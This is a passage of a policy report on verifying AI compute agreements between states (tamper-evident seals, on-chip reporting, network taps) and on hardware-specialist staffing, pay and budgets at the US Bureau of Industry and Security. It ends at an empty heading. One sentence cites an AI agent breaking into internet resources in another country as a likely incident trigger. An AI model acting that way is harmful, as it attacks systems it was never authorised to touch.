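Engineers distinguish tamper-proof equipment, which resists an intruder, from tamper-evident equipment, which only shows that somebody has interfered with it. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve and is often enough for a treaty, since a state caught breaking a seal would have to explain why. MIRI describes one method, in which the maker sets a component in clear resin full of reflective particles. The inspecting body records the particles' positions, so anyone who opened the component would have to put thousands of them back in place to avoid detection.

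Seals work best on things that nobody needs to open, but data centres need constant repairs. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Meta's records for Llama 3 that a cluster has about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. If a quarter of them needed hands-on repair, technicians would have to open and reseal an enclosure about 12 times a day while the verifier watched.

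Tamper-resistant servers are already on sale. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* includes a vendor's claim that it has the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level of a US government security standard for cryptographic equipment. The certificate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an enclosure for a whole rack of liquid-cooled AI chips would withstand tampering in a state's laboratory.

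### Reports from the chip itself

Chips could also sign statements about how much computing they had done, which other chips they were connected to, and where they were. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such chips, drawing on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

They also describe "offline licensing", in which a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence. A licence might allow a certain number of operations, with a counter in the chip that can't run backwards, so the owner can't reuse a licence. If a foreign state issued the licences, it would have a kill switch for the host's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could instead issue its own licences from a few chips that the verifier watches. The verifier would then know about every licence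 but couldn't refuse one.

Some of the technology exists. "Confidential computing" lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result without showing the data to the machine's operator. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But Ansari considers it more suitable for limited tasks on one chip than for whole training runs. VentureBeat describes newer versions from Nvidia and AMD that cover a full rack, but cautions that the companies' claims still have to hold up in production. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, current methods could support the more modest task of proving which version of a model is running, which would let an auditor tell whether a company had changed the model after the safety tests.

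The most ambitious plan is for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs. In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding mechanisms to AI chips to check and automatically enforce the rules of an international agreement. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a fuller three-part study. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie and Aarne (2025), describes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor the AI chip's work, and a secure enclosure to protect both. States could change the rules later by agreeing on new software for this processor. The study covers versions built into new chips and others added to existing ones.

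On-chip methods monitor the calculation directly, whereas inspectors using a tap or power meter have to infer it from outside. But on-chip methods are vulnerable to attack. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

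### People and intelligence

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new hardware, so states could use them soonest. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A verifier could meet employees regularly in person and ask about a narrow set of agreed subjects, which would give anyone who felt guilty about a violation a chance to report it.

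Baker and colleagues think this could fail if a state confines the forbidden project to a small, closely watched group, or if AI systems take over so much of the work that few people know about it. National intelligence agencies don't need the host state's cooperation, so they are the natural fallback for finding secret data centres. They would still need hardware specialists to tell them which purchases, power connections or cooling equipment to look for.

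### How long it would take, and who would do it

| Layer | Who would build or run it | Who would try to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Semiconductor-manufacturing and data-centre engineers | Supply-chain investigators |
| Network taps and speed limits | Network engineers, cryptographers, designers of programmable chips | Specialists in covert communication |
| Re-running declared work | Machine-learning and cluster engineers | Machine-learning researchers who fake training records |
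| Enclosures and seals | Mechanical, electrical and radio engineers | Physical-security specialists |
| On-chip reporting | Chip designers, firmware engineers | Hardware-security laboratories |
| Interviews and intelligence | Intelligence analysts, with technical advisers | Counterintelligence officers |

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. New on-chip mechanisms would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then sell enough to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. Existing confidential computing could spread faster.

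The estimate of several months looks optimistic for anything beyond a first device. Nearly a year after it appeared, the most detailed tap design still had not been demonstrated in hardware. Baker and colleagues also point out that precise verification might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A verifier could use fewer, for example one per rack, if it accepted larger errors.

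The engineers who build a device cannot be the only ones to test it. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack their device. Few people have the right mix of skills, and some of them already know each other. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), held in San Francisco in May, brought together people from machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security.

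### Would either side trust the equipment?

Sceptics argue that neither state would believe a report from hardware the other had made. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The host state also has reason to be suspicious, because a foreign monitoring device in its best data centre could be very useful for spying.

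*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, by Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a design in which each side has to trust only its own processors. The link that carries hashes to the verifier passes through a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light to each party. The host can check that only hashes leave the building, and the verifier can check that nobody has changed them.

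The device also overwrites unused parts of each data packet with random numbers, because a host could otherwise hide messages there. If either party chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. Both therefore commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. The combined number has a 1 wherever the two differ, so 0110 from the host and 1010 from the verifier give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose its number at random.

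The same principle can apply to repeating a computation to check it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each state supply a computer it trusts, and that both computers repeat the same job so the results can be compared. If the results differ, at least one machine is wrong and people have to investigate.

The devices that the parties do need to trust can be simple. A network tap, for example, doesn't need the most advanced chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could make its parts together in an older factory. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on an open design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample.

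This answers the objection about untrusted AI chips fairly well. It is less effective at dealing with the building around them. The design assumes that no data can bypass the tap, but the host owns the walls, the power supply and the plumbing. Joint inspection of a tap also can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a system to check AI agreements between states. It has around 300 inspectors, who make about 3,000 visits a year under agreements that cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find, count and weigh containers, measure radiation, and check seals and cameras. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories examine for particles of uranium or plutonium. New inspectors usually have a degree in science or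 engineering and take an introductory course of about three months that includes practice at a nuclear plant.

The IAEA makes about ten visits a year for each inspector. At that ratio, an AI treaty that covered 500 large data centres and required two visits a year to each would need roughly 100 inspectors. If the treaty instead relied on sealed enclosures, and each site needed four people to supervise repairs around the clock, it would need 2,000. The number of jobs could therefore depend more on the method of checking than on the number of sites.

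Checking AI chips would differ from checking nuclear material in several ways. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and that amount has been fairly stable. But developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI ability, so a hidden cluster that is harmless at first could become dangerous. There are also many chips to track. Nvidia shipped an estimated 500,000 H100s in 2023, and analysts expected it to ship between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. And while a sealed container of nuclear material can stay closed for years, data centres replace failed chips all the time.

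The largest difference from checking a nuclear agreement is that the same chip can forecast the weather one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors may find particles from uranium enrichment years later, but a calculation leaves no such trace once the owner has wiped the chip's memory. A treaty on AI therefore needs a reliable record made while the calculation runs.

Even the IAEA doesn't depend on its inspectors alone. As Baker and colleagues note, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

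### Is there an agreement to check?

In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he didn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Verification is meant to address this worry, and calls to control the pace of AI have since become more common. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only step of the three it could take alone.

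Governments have gone less far. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold talks by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel.

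On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had established an AI dialogue with China. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither this exchange nor an incident channel limits how much computing a country may use or lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, so there is not yet a rule for the devices to verify.

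Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need "some technical staff dedicated to this function". He sees an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in the other country as a likely trigger for a warning. The first hires would therefore probably be people who understand software and network security.

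## Who does this work now, and why is it hard to hire more of them?

Because states have no AI agreement to verify yet, most of the public servants who regulate AI hardware work at BIS. They are a minority of its staff, because the bureau also licenses exports of machine tools, chemicals, aircraft parts and some firearms. They are hard to count because some published figures give the number of posts Congress has funded, while others give the number of people employed.

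### How many people BIS has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 585 funded posts in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. At the end of that year 52 were vacant, which left 533 people. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists its investigators, engineers and officers abroad separately. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the bureau, gave a newer figure for enforcement posts in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The latest count of special agents, the bureau's criminal investigators, comes from an *Atlantic* article of 24 November 2026 that the conservative news site RedState summarised.

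| Group | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funded posts | 585 (52 vacant) | September 2024 | GAO |
| Licensing side (Export Administration) | 218 posts | Fiscal year 2024 | GAO |
| Enforcement side | 299 posts | July 2026 | Kessler |
| Special agents | about 150 | June 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Special agents | fewer than 200 | November 2026 | RedState |
| Technical staff who make licence determinations | 33 | June 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
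| Export control officers abroad | 12 | June 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The 299 enforcement posts include the 200 or so agents, as well as analysts and a small office that polices rules on foreign boycotts. The enforcement side had 247 posts in 2024, a figure the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* also gives. If the rest of BIS has stayed the same size since then, the bureau now has about 637 posts.

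BIS gained 182 posts between 2013 and 2024, but Export Administration, which decides licences, gained only one, going from 217 to 218. Meanwhile, the number of licence applications it processed rose by about half, to 37,943 in 2023. GAO traced 104 of the added posts to a new office for technology supply chains, which is best known for a rule against Chinese software in cars. Another 76 went to enforcement.

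The Commerce Department has also assigned three or four BIS agents at a time to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *The Atlantic*. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* includes the department's reply that the assignments were temporary and that Lutnick had faced an exceptional level of credible threats. Three or four agents are about 2% of the force, so their absence could have delayed particular cases but would not have reduced overall enforcement capacity much.

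### How many of them are engineers

The figure of 33 technical staff bears most directly on the forecast. When an agent stops a shipment, a technical specialist in Export Administration has to establish what the goods are and whether sending them to that destination required a licence. Agents and prosecutors use this "licence determination" to obtain warrants and file charges, and the specialist may later have to defend it in court as a witness.

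BIS made 3,411 licence determinations in 2023. Split among 33 people, that would be about 100 each, or two a week, on top of any ordinary licence applications they review. The bureau said it had one technical specialist for every five investigators. If it now has nearly 200 investigators and the same number of specialists, the ratio is about one to six.

Few of the 33 can be chip specialists. When BIS asked for more technical staff in 2025, it described them as engineers, chemists and biologists. The US control list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and AI chips and servers fall under two of them (electronics and computers). If the 33 were split evenly across the categories, six or seven would work on those two. The true number could be higher, given how much attention chips now receive, but it would reach 20 only if the split were very uneven.

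Engineers at the other departments that review licence applications also do some of the technical work, and they can challenge a mistaken classification before BIS issues a licence. They are less help to an agent who needs a determination within days to keep holding a shipment.

### Twelve officers abroad, or 25?

In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. An earlier Senate investigation counted 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. In July 2026, however, Kessler told the House committee that he wanted to raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" from 25 to 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's commentary, treats these 25 as export control officers. Four months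 later *The Atlantic* still reported about a dozen agents overseas.

The most likely explanation is that Kessler was counting funded posts and *The Atlantic* was counting people. He gave the figure of 25 immediately after the 299 enforcement "positions". A year earlier, he had asked for enough money to go from 12 officers to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so 25 would fit if Congress had funded most of that request. Moving an investigator and a family abroad takes time, and posts can stay empty for months. Alternatively, Kessler's phrase may cover analysts or other staff who aren't export control officers. In either case, about a dozen is the safer figure for officers who could visit a data centre today.

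The officers also check goods other than AI hardware. BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in the last fiscal year before its June 2025 budget request. That would be about 120 for each of the 12 officers if they had made them all, though agents based in the United States also travel to make checks. An officer may look at AI servers one day and a machine tool or a chemical plant the next, which makes it hard to learn much about any of them.

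### Who has left

Four former Commerce Department officials spoke to CBS News in November 2026 for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. According to RedState, former officials said the department had lost up to 50 skilled employees over 18 months, including semiconductor specialists and people who enforced export controls. CBS asked the department about the allegations but got no reply.

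The estimate is an upper limit from former officials, and it doesn't include a separate count of engineers. If all 50 people came from BIS, they would be about 9% of its 533 people, or roughly 6% a year, which is close to the normal rate of departures from the federal civil service. But the former officials were counting only skilled employees, so total turnover was presumably higher. Which employees left also matters more than how many. Losing three chip engineers from a group of six or seven would be a serious problem even if the bureau replaced all 50 people with new agents.

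People familiar with BIS gave some support to this account. They told Bloomberg that the agency had suffered a "brain drain" of experienced career staff over two years, which had led to bottlenecks (*Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, carried by Singapore's The Straits Times). A BIS spokesperson disputed their description of the agency and defended its control of information and the relationship between Kessler and Lutnick, but the reply as published included no staffing figures.

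Most of the people named as leaving were senior managers. According to Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*, Kevin Kurland left in December 2025 after 28 years at BIS, and Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, went to the machinery maker Caterpillar. Matthew Borman, for decades one of the most influential export control officials, joined a law firm. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat* reported that Liz Cannon, the head of the technology supply-chain office, resigned in January 2026 after pressure from senior officials, and that one of her deputies had gone on administrative leave the week before. BIS said the changes would strengthen that office.

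Losing managers makes it harder to hire engineers, because managers judge the candidates and teach new hires how the bureau works. A recruit from a chip company would know how to calculate a chip's TPP but not how BIS had ruled on a similar product four years earlier. GAO's auditors encountered a similar loss of knowledge when they asked whether anyone had used the bureau's 2016 workforce plan after 2017. BIS could not confirm that anyone had, because the employees who had worked on the plan had left.

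The effect on licensing is harder to establish. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time. A shortage of staff could cause that, but so could instructions from superiors. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a months-long pause that began soon after the administration took office, when licensing officers were ordered to suspend all processing. A person familiar with the bureau also blamed a 43-day government shutdown. More engineers would not have shortened the pause or the shutdown.

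### The other public bodies

It is unclear how many hardware specialists work at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and the UK institute said it had over 100 technical staff. Both bodies work mostly on AI models, so most of their technical staff are probably machine-learning researchers and software engineers. CAISI can borrow staff from its parent agency, NIST, whose laboratories employ people who measure semiconductors.

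The AI Office may need only a few hardware specialists for its work on compute figures, but with a team that small, one resignation could remove much of its ability to question a developer's calculations.

### Outside government

The best-known estimate of the number of specialists outside government comes from Grunewald's career review for 80,000 Hours. In mid-2023 he estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 20 people were working full-time on compute governance, plus another 3 to 12 forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. He asked some people in the field, added up the specialists he knew of, and raised the top of the range to allow for those he had missed.

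He counted only people who aimed to reduce existential risk, and he left out operations and other support staff. The figure would normally exclude an Nvidia engineer who designs attestation or a BIS licensing specialist, but it includes policy researchers who may never have designed or repaired a chip. So it isn't a count of hardware specialists, and adding it to the BIS figures would make little sense.

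The estimate is also more than three years old. Several groups have since begun to build network taps, traffic limits and detectors, so the field has almost certainly grown. Even if it had tripled, it would have only 30 to 60 people working on compute governance. Grunewald listed Washington think tanks such as RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security among the field's employers. A small field of this kind can supply advisers and the occasional senior official, but it couldn't staff an inspectorate.

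### What the jobs involve

A 2026 advertisement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Senior Export Compliance Specialist Job in Washington, DC*, shows that a new job in chip control need not be a hardware job. The specialist helps to plan and run the programme for export control officers abroad day to day, including its budgets. The post is open to US citizens and nationals. The work matters to hardware regulation because officers can't inspect anything unless someone organises their postings, but a capable administrator could do it without any knowledge of chips.

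The engineering posts that BIS wants are quite different. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says that the 38 specialists in the 2027 request would make licence determinations and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. Good candidates would need to identify an unfamiliar server from its parts, explain to a jury why a small difference in model number matters, and stay calm while a defence lawyer disputes their calculations, and many excellent chip designers would hate that work.

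The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 advertisements for research engineers offered total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. The advertisements were mainly for people who could build and test machine-learning systems. That fits the institute's work but wouldn't bring in someone who could attack a signing key.

For people coming from industry, the useful question is how much of the job they could do in their first month. Grunewald lists chip design, hardware security, cryptography, semiconductor manufacturing, cloud computing and distributed computing among the promising backgrounds. They fit different tasks:

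| Background | Could start on | Would still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Checking TPP, spotting chips designed around a threshold | Export law, giving evidence |
| Data-centre technician or engineer | Inspecting sites, reading power and cooling records | Sampling, handling evidence |
| Engineer who runs training clusters | Checking utilisation and job logs | The rules on what compute counts |
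| Firmware or hardware-security engineer | Testing attestation and location reports | How the chip trade works |
| Semiconductor manufacturing engineer | Estimating a factory's output, checking packagers' statements | How developers use the chips |
| Customs or criminal investigator | Tracing sales and shell companies | Recognising servers and parts |

Grunewald notes that jobs in the chip industry typically require an undergraduate degree in computer engineering, and that some people can move straight from the industry into a senior policy role. *Technical governance*, the later 80,000 Hours review, puts more weight on being able to explain technical points to non-specialists. That is probably right for a witness or a policy adviser, but someone who has to decide whether a chip's firmware is genuine needs experience breaking into chips, even if they explain things well.

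### The pay gap

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office jobs, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. An experienced engineer who joined in Washington at grade 13, a common level for specialists, would have started at about $120,000. Nvidia reported in its 2025 filing to shareholders that its median employee had received about $301,000, including shares, in the previous financial year. That median covers every kind of job in every country, so a senior chip architect in California would have earned considerably more.

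Kessler asked for $11.7 million for 38 specialist posts, or about $308,000 each. That has to cover benefits, equipment and overheads as well as salary, yet it is only about what Nvidia pays its median employee.

Engineers who leave a chip company for government can lose shares as well as salary. Chip companies usually grant shares that employees receive in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. If the share price has risen steeply, the lost instalments may be worth more than the difference in salary. 80,000 Hours adds that the pay gap widens with seniority and that government jobs can be less secure than technical jobs in industry. A regulator may therefore recruit young engineers but lose them at about the time they become good witnesses.

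The pay gap is much smaller for some of the backgrounds in the table. Data-centre technicians, university researchers and many customs investigators earn far less than Nvidia employees, and a federal job might pay them more than they make now. BIS would have the most difficulty hiring chip architects and hardware-security engineers, but it needs only a small number of them.

### Citizenship, clearance and conflicts of interest

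The BIS vacancy is open only to US citizens and nationals, which excludes many of the people who design American chips. CSET estimated in 2020 that about 40% of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the United States were born abroad. Some of them have become citizens and can apply, but green card holders cannot. The European Commission normally hires only EU citizens, which rules out most engineers in California and Taiwan.

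Some posts also require a security clearance, which 80,000 Hours describes as slow and hard to get. An engineer in licensing might need one because, according to GAO's audit, BIS sends applications to the other departments through a classified system and keeps its reports on risky foreign buyers on a separate website classified as secret. Officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could use that site and that getting access for more people took time.

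Dividing the work can reduce this obstacle. BIS's internal system for processing applications is unclassified, and a chip's speed is not a secret. An engineer waiting for a clearance could check the technical part of an application while a cleared colleague looks at the buyer. This works less well for judging whether a buyer could use the chips for weapons, because the most useful evidence may be in the classified report.

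Conflicts of interest also make it hard to hire engineers from chip companies. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, apart from small exempt holdings. An engineer from Nvidia who owned a lot of its shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. Even after selling, ethics rules would generally keep the engineer off cases in which a recent employer is a party for a year, unless the agency authorised an exception. This would hardly matter for someone from a company that makes a minor component. But Nvidia makes most of the chips that BIS worries about, so its former engineers would usually spend their first year off the cases they know most about.

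Officials who hope to work for a chipmaker later may also have a conflict of interest, since they may be reluctant to annoy it now. The moves to Caterpillar and a law firm show that industry values experience at BIS, though nothing suggests that those officials did anything improper. Long bans on returning to industry would reduce this risk, but would also put off the engineers BIS wants, many of whom would see government as a few years' break from a career in chips. University and national-laboratory engineers usually have fewer conflicts but know less about the newest commercial products.

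### Is hiring the bottleneck, or are the posts missing?

Federal hiring is slow even for jobs that don't require a security clearance. An agency normally has to advertise the job, rate and rank the applicants, and apply the legal preference for veterans. Hiring took about 100 days on average across the government in 2023. An engineer with another offer may not wait that long, especially if the next stage is a clearance investigation of unknown length that covers foreign relatives and old debts.

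BIS also plans only a year ahead, though the government's personnel office recommends workforce plans that cover two to three years. GAO found that the bureau last made a bureau-wide plan in 2016, and officials said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget. BIS concluded in a March 2024 assessment that it needed more enforcement staff and technical experts, but it did not show GAO the model behind its numbers. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to make a long-term plan. Without one, BIS can't easily start looking for a hardware-security engineer two years before a new law requires somebody to test location devices.

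Discussions of this hiring problem often cite the wider shortage of semiconductor workers. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics projected that American chip companies would create about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that about 67,000 of them might go unfilled. The Association was lobbying for more training and immigration at the time, so it had a reason to make the shortage look large. A national shortage pushes up salaries, but it can't by itself explain why a regulator couldn't fill 38 posts, or about one for every 9,000 people who worked in the industry at the time.

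BIS had 52 empty posts in 2024, which was 9% of the total, spread evenly across the licensing, enforcement and supply-chain offices. That is consistent with ordinary turnover in a bureau that takes several months to replace somebody, so it doesn't show that BIS was failing to fill its posts. The main limit at the time seems to have been the number of posts that Congress had funded. However, a post doesn't count as vacant if the bureau has filled it with a less suitable person. The figures also predate most of the departures that former officials describe, and the mood has not improved since. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cited sources who described some export control officers as "very frustrated" and "dispirited".

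### Faster hiring and better pay

Direct-hire authority lets an agency hire without rating and ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. BIS used it for the compliance post described above. It should save some weeks, but it doesn't raise the salary or speed up a security clearance.

Commerce used special hiring authority on a larger scale for the CHIPS Program Office, which it set up after the 2022 CHIPS Act to distribute subsidies for semiconductor factories. By March 2025 only 22 people remained, about 14% of the original staff, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk ally leading CHIPS Act office purge*. This implies that the office started with about 157 people. President Trump disliked the subsidies, so the cuts are weak evidence about the quality of the recruits, but they give an engineer good reason to ask how long a specially created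 post will last.

BIS had more success with temporary hiring. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress gave the bureau extra money, and it used some of it to create 57 temporary positions. Over the next two years it moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, 30 in licensing and 26 in enforcement. This let BIS bring people in when the work arrived and keep them when regular funding became available. It would not have worked if the bureau had had no permanent vacancies.

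The UK AI Security Institute tops up civil service salaries with an allowance for technical skills. At the highest level in its 2025 advertisements, the allowance made up more than half of the total pay of £145,000. The number of technical staff it has suggests that this can work, at least in London and for a body whose research itself attracts applicants. US agencies have a weaker version, generally a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year that a new employee agrees to stay, for up to four years. On a salary of $150,000 that would add $37,500 a year, which helps to recruit a university researcher but not much to recruit somebody from Nvidia.

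### Borrowing people

Fellowships place scientists and engineers in government, usually for a year or two, and often pay them from outside the agency's budget. Grunewald recommends fellowships as a way into the field for people who already know hardware. They suit advisory work, where a fellow can explain the difference between peak speed and real use to colleagues who will stay after the fellow leaves, better than they suit criminal cases. Commerce says its investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, and it was still unresolved in November 2026, so a fellow who had examined the evidence at the start could easily have left before anyone needed a witness.

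Secondments can last longer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofit and federally funded research centres for two years, extendable to four. The employee can keep the home institution's salary and the agency can reimburse it, which gets around the federal pay scale without new legislation. Commercial chipmakers don't qualify. This avoids the worst conflicts of interest but excludes the engineers with the most current knowledge.

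The national laboratories could help most with the difficult tests. Contractors run nearly all of the Department of Energy's laboratories, so their scientists aren't on the General Schedule, and many already have clearances. Los Alamos has trained international nuclear inspectors in measurement for decades. A laboratory with the right equipment could buy a batch of AI chips, try to extract their keys and tell BIS how much the attack cost. BIS wouldn't have to build its own laboratory. The Department of Energy already reviews export licences, which should make the arrangement easier. BIS would still have to pay, and it would be competing with nuclear weapons work for the same people's time.

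Private contractors are quicker to bring in. When BIS set up its supply-chain office, Commerce hired one to estimate the workload and advise on structure and staffing. Intelligence agencies routinely use contractors for engineering help, and 80,000 Hours mentions this as a route into technical work for people with clearances. But a firm that tests chips for BIS may also want Nvidia's business, so the contract would have to specify which customers the firm must give up. An official must still decide whether to grant or refuse a licence, and must know enough to notice a bad test.

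### Training the staff it already has

BIS already has nearly 200 people who know how to investigate, collect evidence and question reluctant witnesses. Teaching them some hardware may be easier than turning engineers into investigators. An agent could learn in a few days to recognise an eight-chip server, tell the H100 card from the more powerful server version, and ask for serial numbers to be read through software instead of from a label. Learning about data-centre power, cooling and networking would take longer, perhaps about as long as the three-month introductory course for nuclear inspectors.

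One or two engineers could train the whole enforcement staff and answer questions by phone during visits. The bureau's few chip specialists would then have more time for licence determinations, and an export control officer in Singapore would not have to wait for one of them to fly in. But a three-month course won't equip agents to resolve cases where the evidence itself is in doubt. If an operator's chips report the right serial numbers but an agent suspects that somebody has altered the firmware, BIS will need one of the few people who can take the chip apart.

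## Which laws, budgets and enforcement problems are creating the demand?

The argument for more hardware specialists is that laws give regulators duties they can't carry out without technical work, and somebody has to do that work. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, for example, the bureau has to know whether a data centre abroad gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP. Somebody must identify the chips, add up their TPP and decide whether two sites count as linked. BIS needs money to employ that person, so its budget is the most direct evidence of demand.

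### What BIS asked for

BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It had received $235 million for 2026, so the increase would be 91.5%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The money would pay for these new posts:

| New posts | Number |
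|---|---|
| Export enforcement agents | 290 |
| Enforcement support specialists | 23 |
| Analysts who develop leads and help to prosecute cases | 57 |
| Specialised engineers and technical experts | 38 |
| Analysts for tariff investigations | 40 |
| Total | 448 |

Law firms disagree about whether the 1,077 posts in the BIS budget request for FY 2027 are an increase or a total. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (2026) treats them as the increase, whereas Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quote the request as seeking "$450 million and 1,077 positions", which sounds like a total. The arithmetic supports a total, because subtracting the 448 new posts leaves 629, close to the 637 that the bureau's earlier figures imply. Adding 1,077 posts would almost triple the bureau's staff on less than twice the money.

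Sources also disagree about the enforcement budget. Kessler told the House committee in July that it would rise from $122 million to $301 million, but a law firm's commentary on Mondaq gives about $255 million. Another commentary puts the cost of the new agents and officers abroad at $151.9 million (Mondaq). Adding that to the existing $122 million gives about $274 million, which is more than the law firm's total, so Kessler's figure is more likely to be right.

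The 40 new export control officers abroad are probably among the 290 agents, though several summaries list them as additional. Kessler said that enforcement would grow by 370 posts, and the 290 agents and 23 support specialists in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), plus the 57 analysts, already add up to exactly 370.

Engineers make up about a tenth of the agents, analysts and engineers in the request (38 of 385). BIS wants slightly more people for tariff investigations than it wants engineers. Cost doesn't seem to explain the small number of engineers, since the request works out at roughly $524,000 for each new agent, including the cost of posting some overseas, and $308,000 for each engineer. The White House's summary, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, promises "hundreds of new Special Agent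 law enforcement officers" and more tariff investigations but doesn't mention engineers.

Hiring 38 more people, however, would more than double the technical staff, from 33 to 71. But the ratio of specialists to agents would still fall. BIS had one technical specialist for every five investigators in 2025. With the 290 recruits, it would have about 490 agents, or one specialist for every seven. To keep the 2025 ratio, BIS would need 98 specialists, so it would have to hire 65 instead of 38.

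BIS made 3,411 licence determinations in 2023, or about 23 for each of the roughly 150 agents it had in 2025. If 490 agents needed determinations at the same rate, each of the 71 specialists would have to make about three a week, up from two. The increase might be smaller, because BIS needs to classify each model only once. Even so, the request would probably leave BIS shorter of engineers, relative to its agents, than it is now.

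Only some of the 38 new staff would know about chips. The number would be about eight if a fifth of the posts went to electronics and computers, in line with their share of the control list's categories, and 19 if half did.

### Whether Congress will pay

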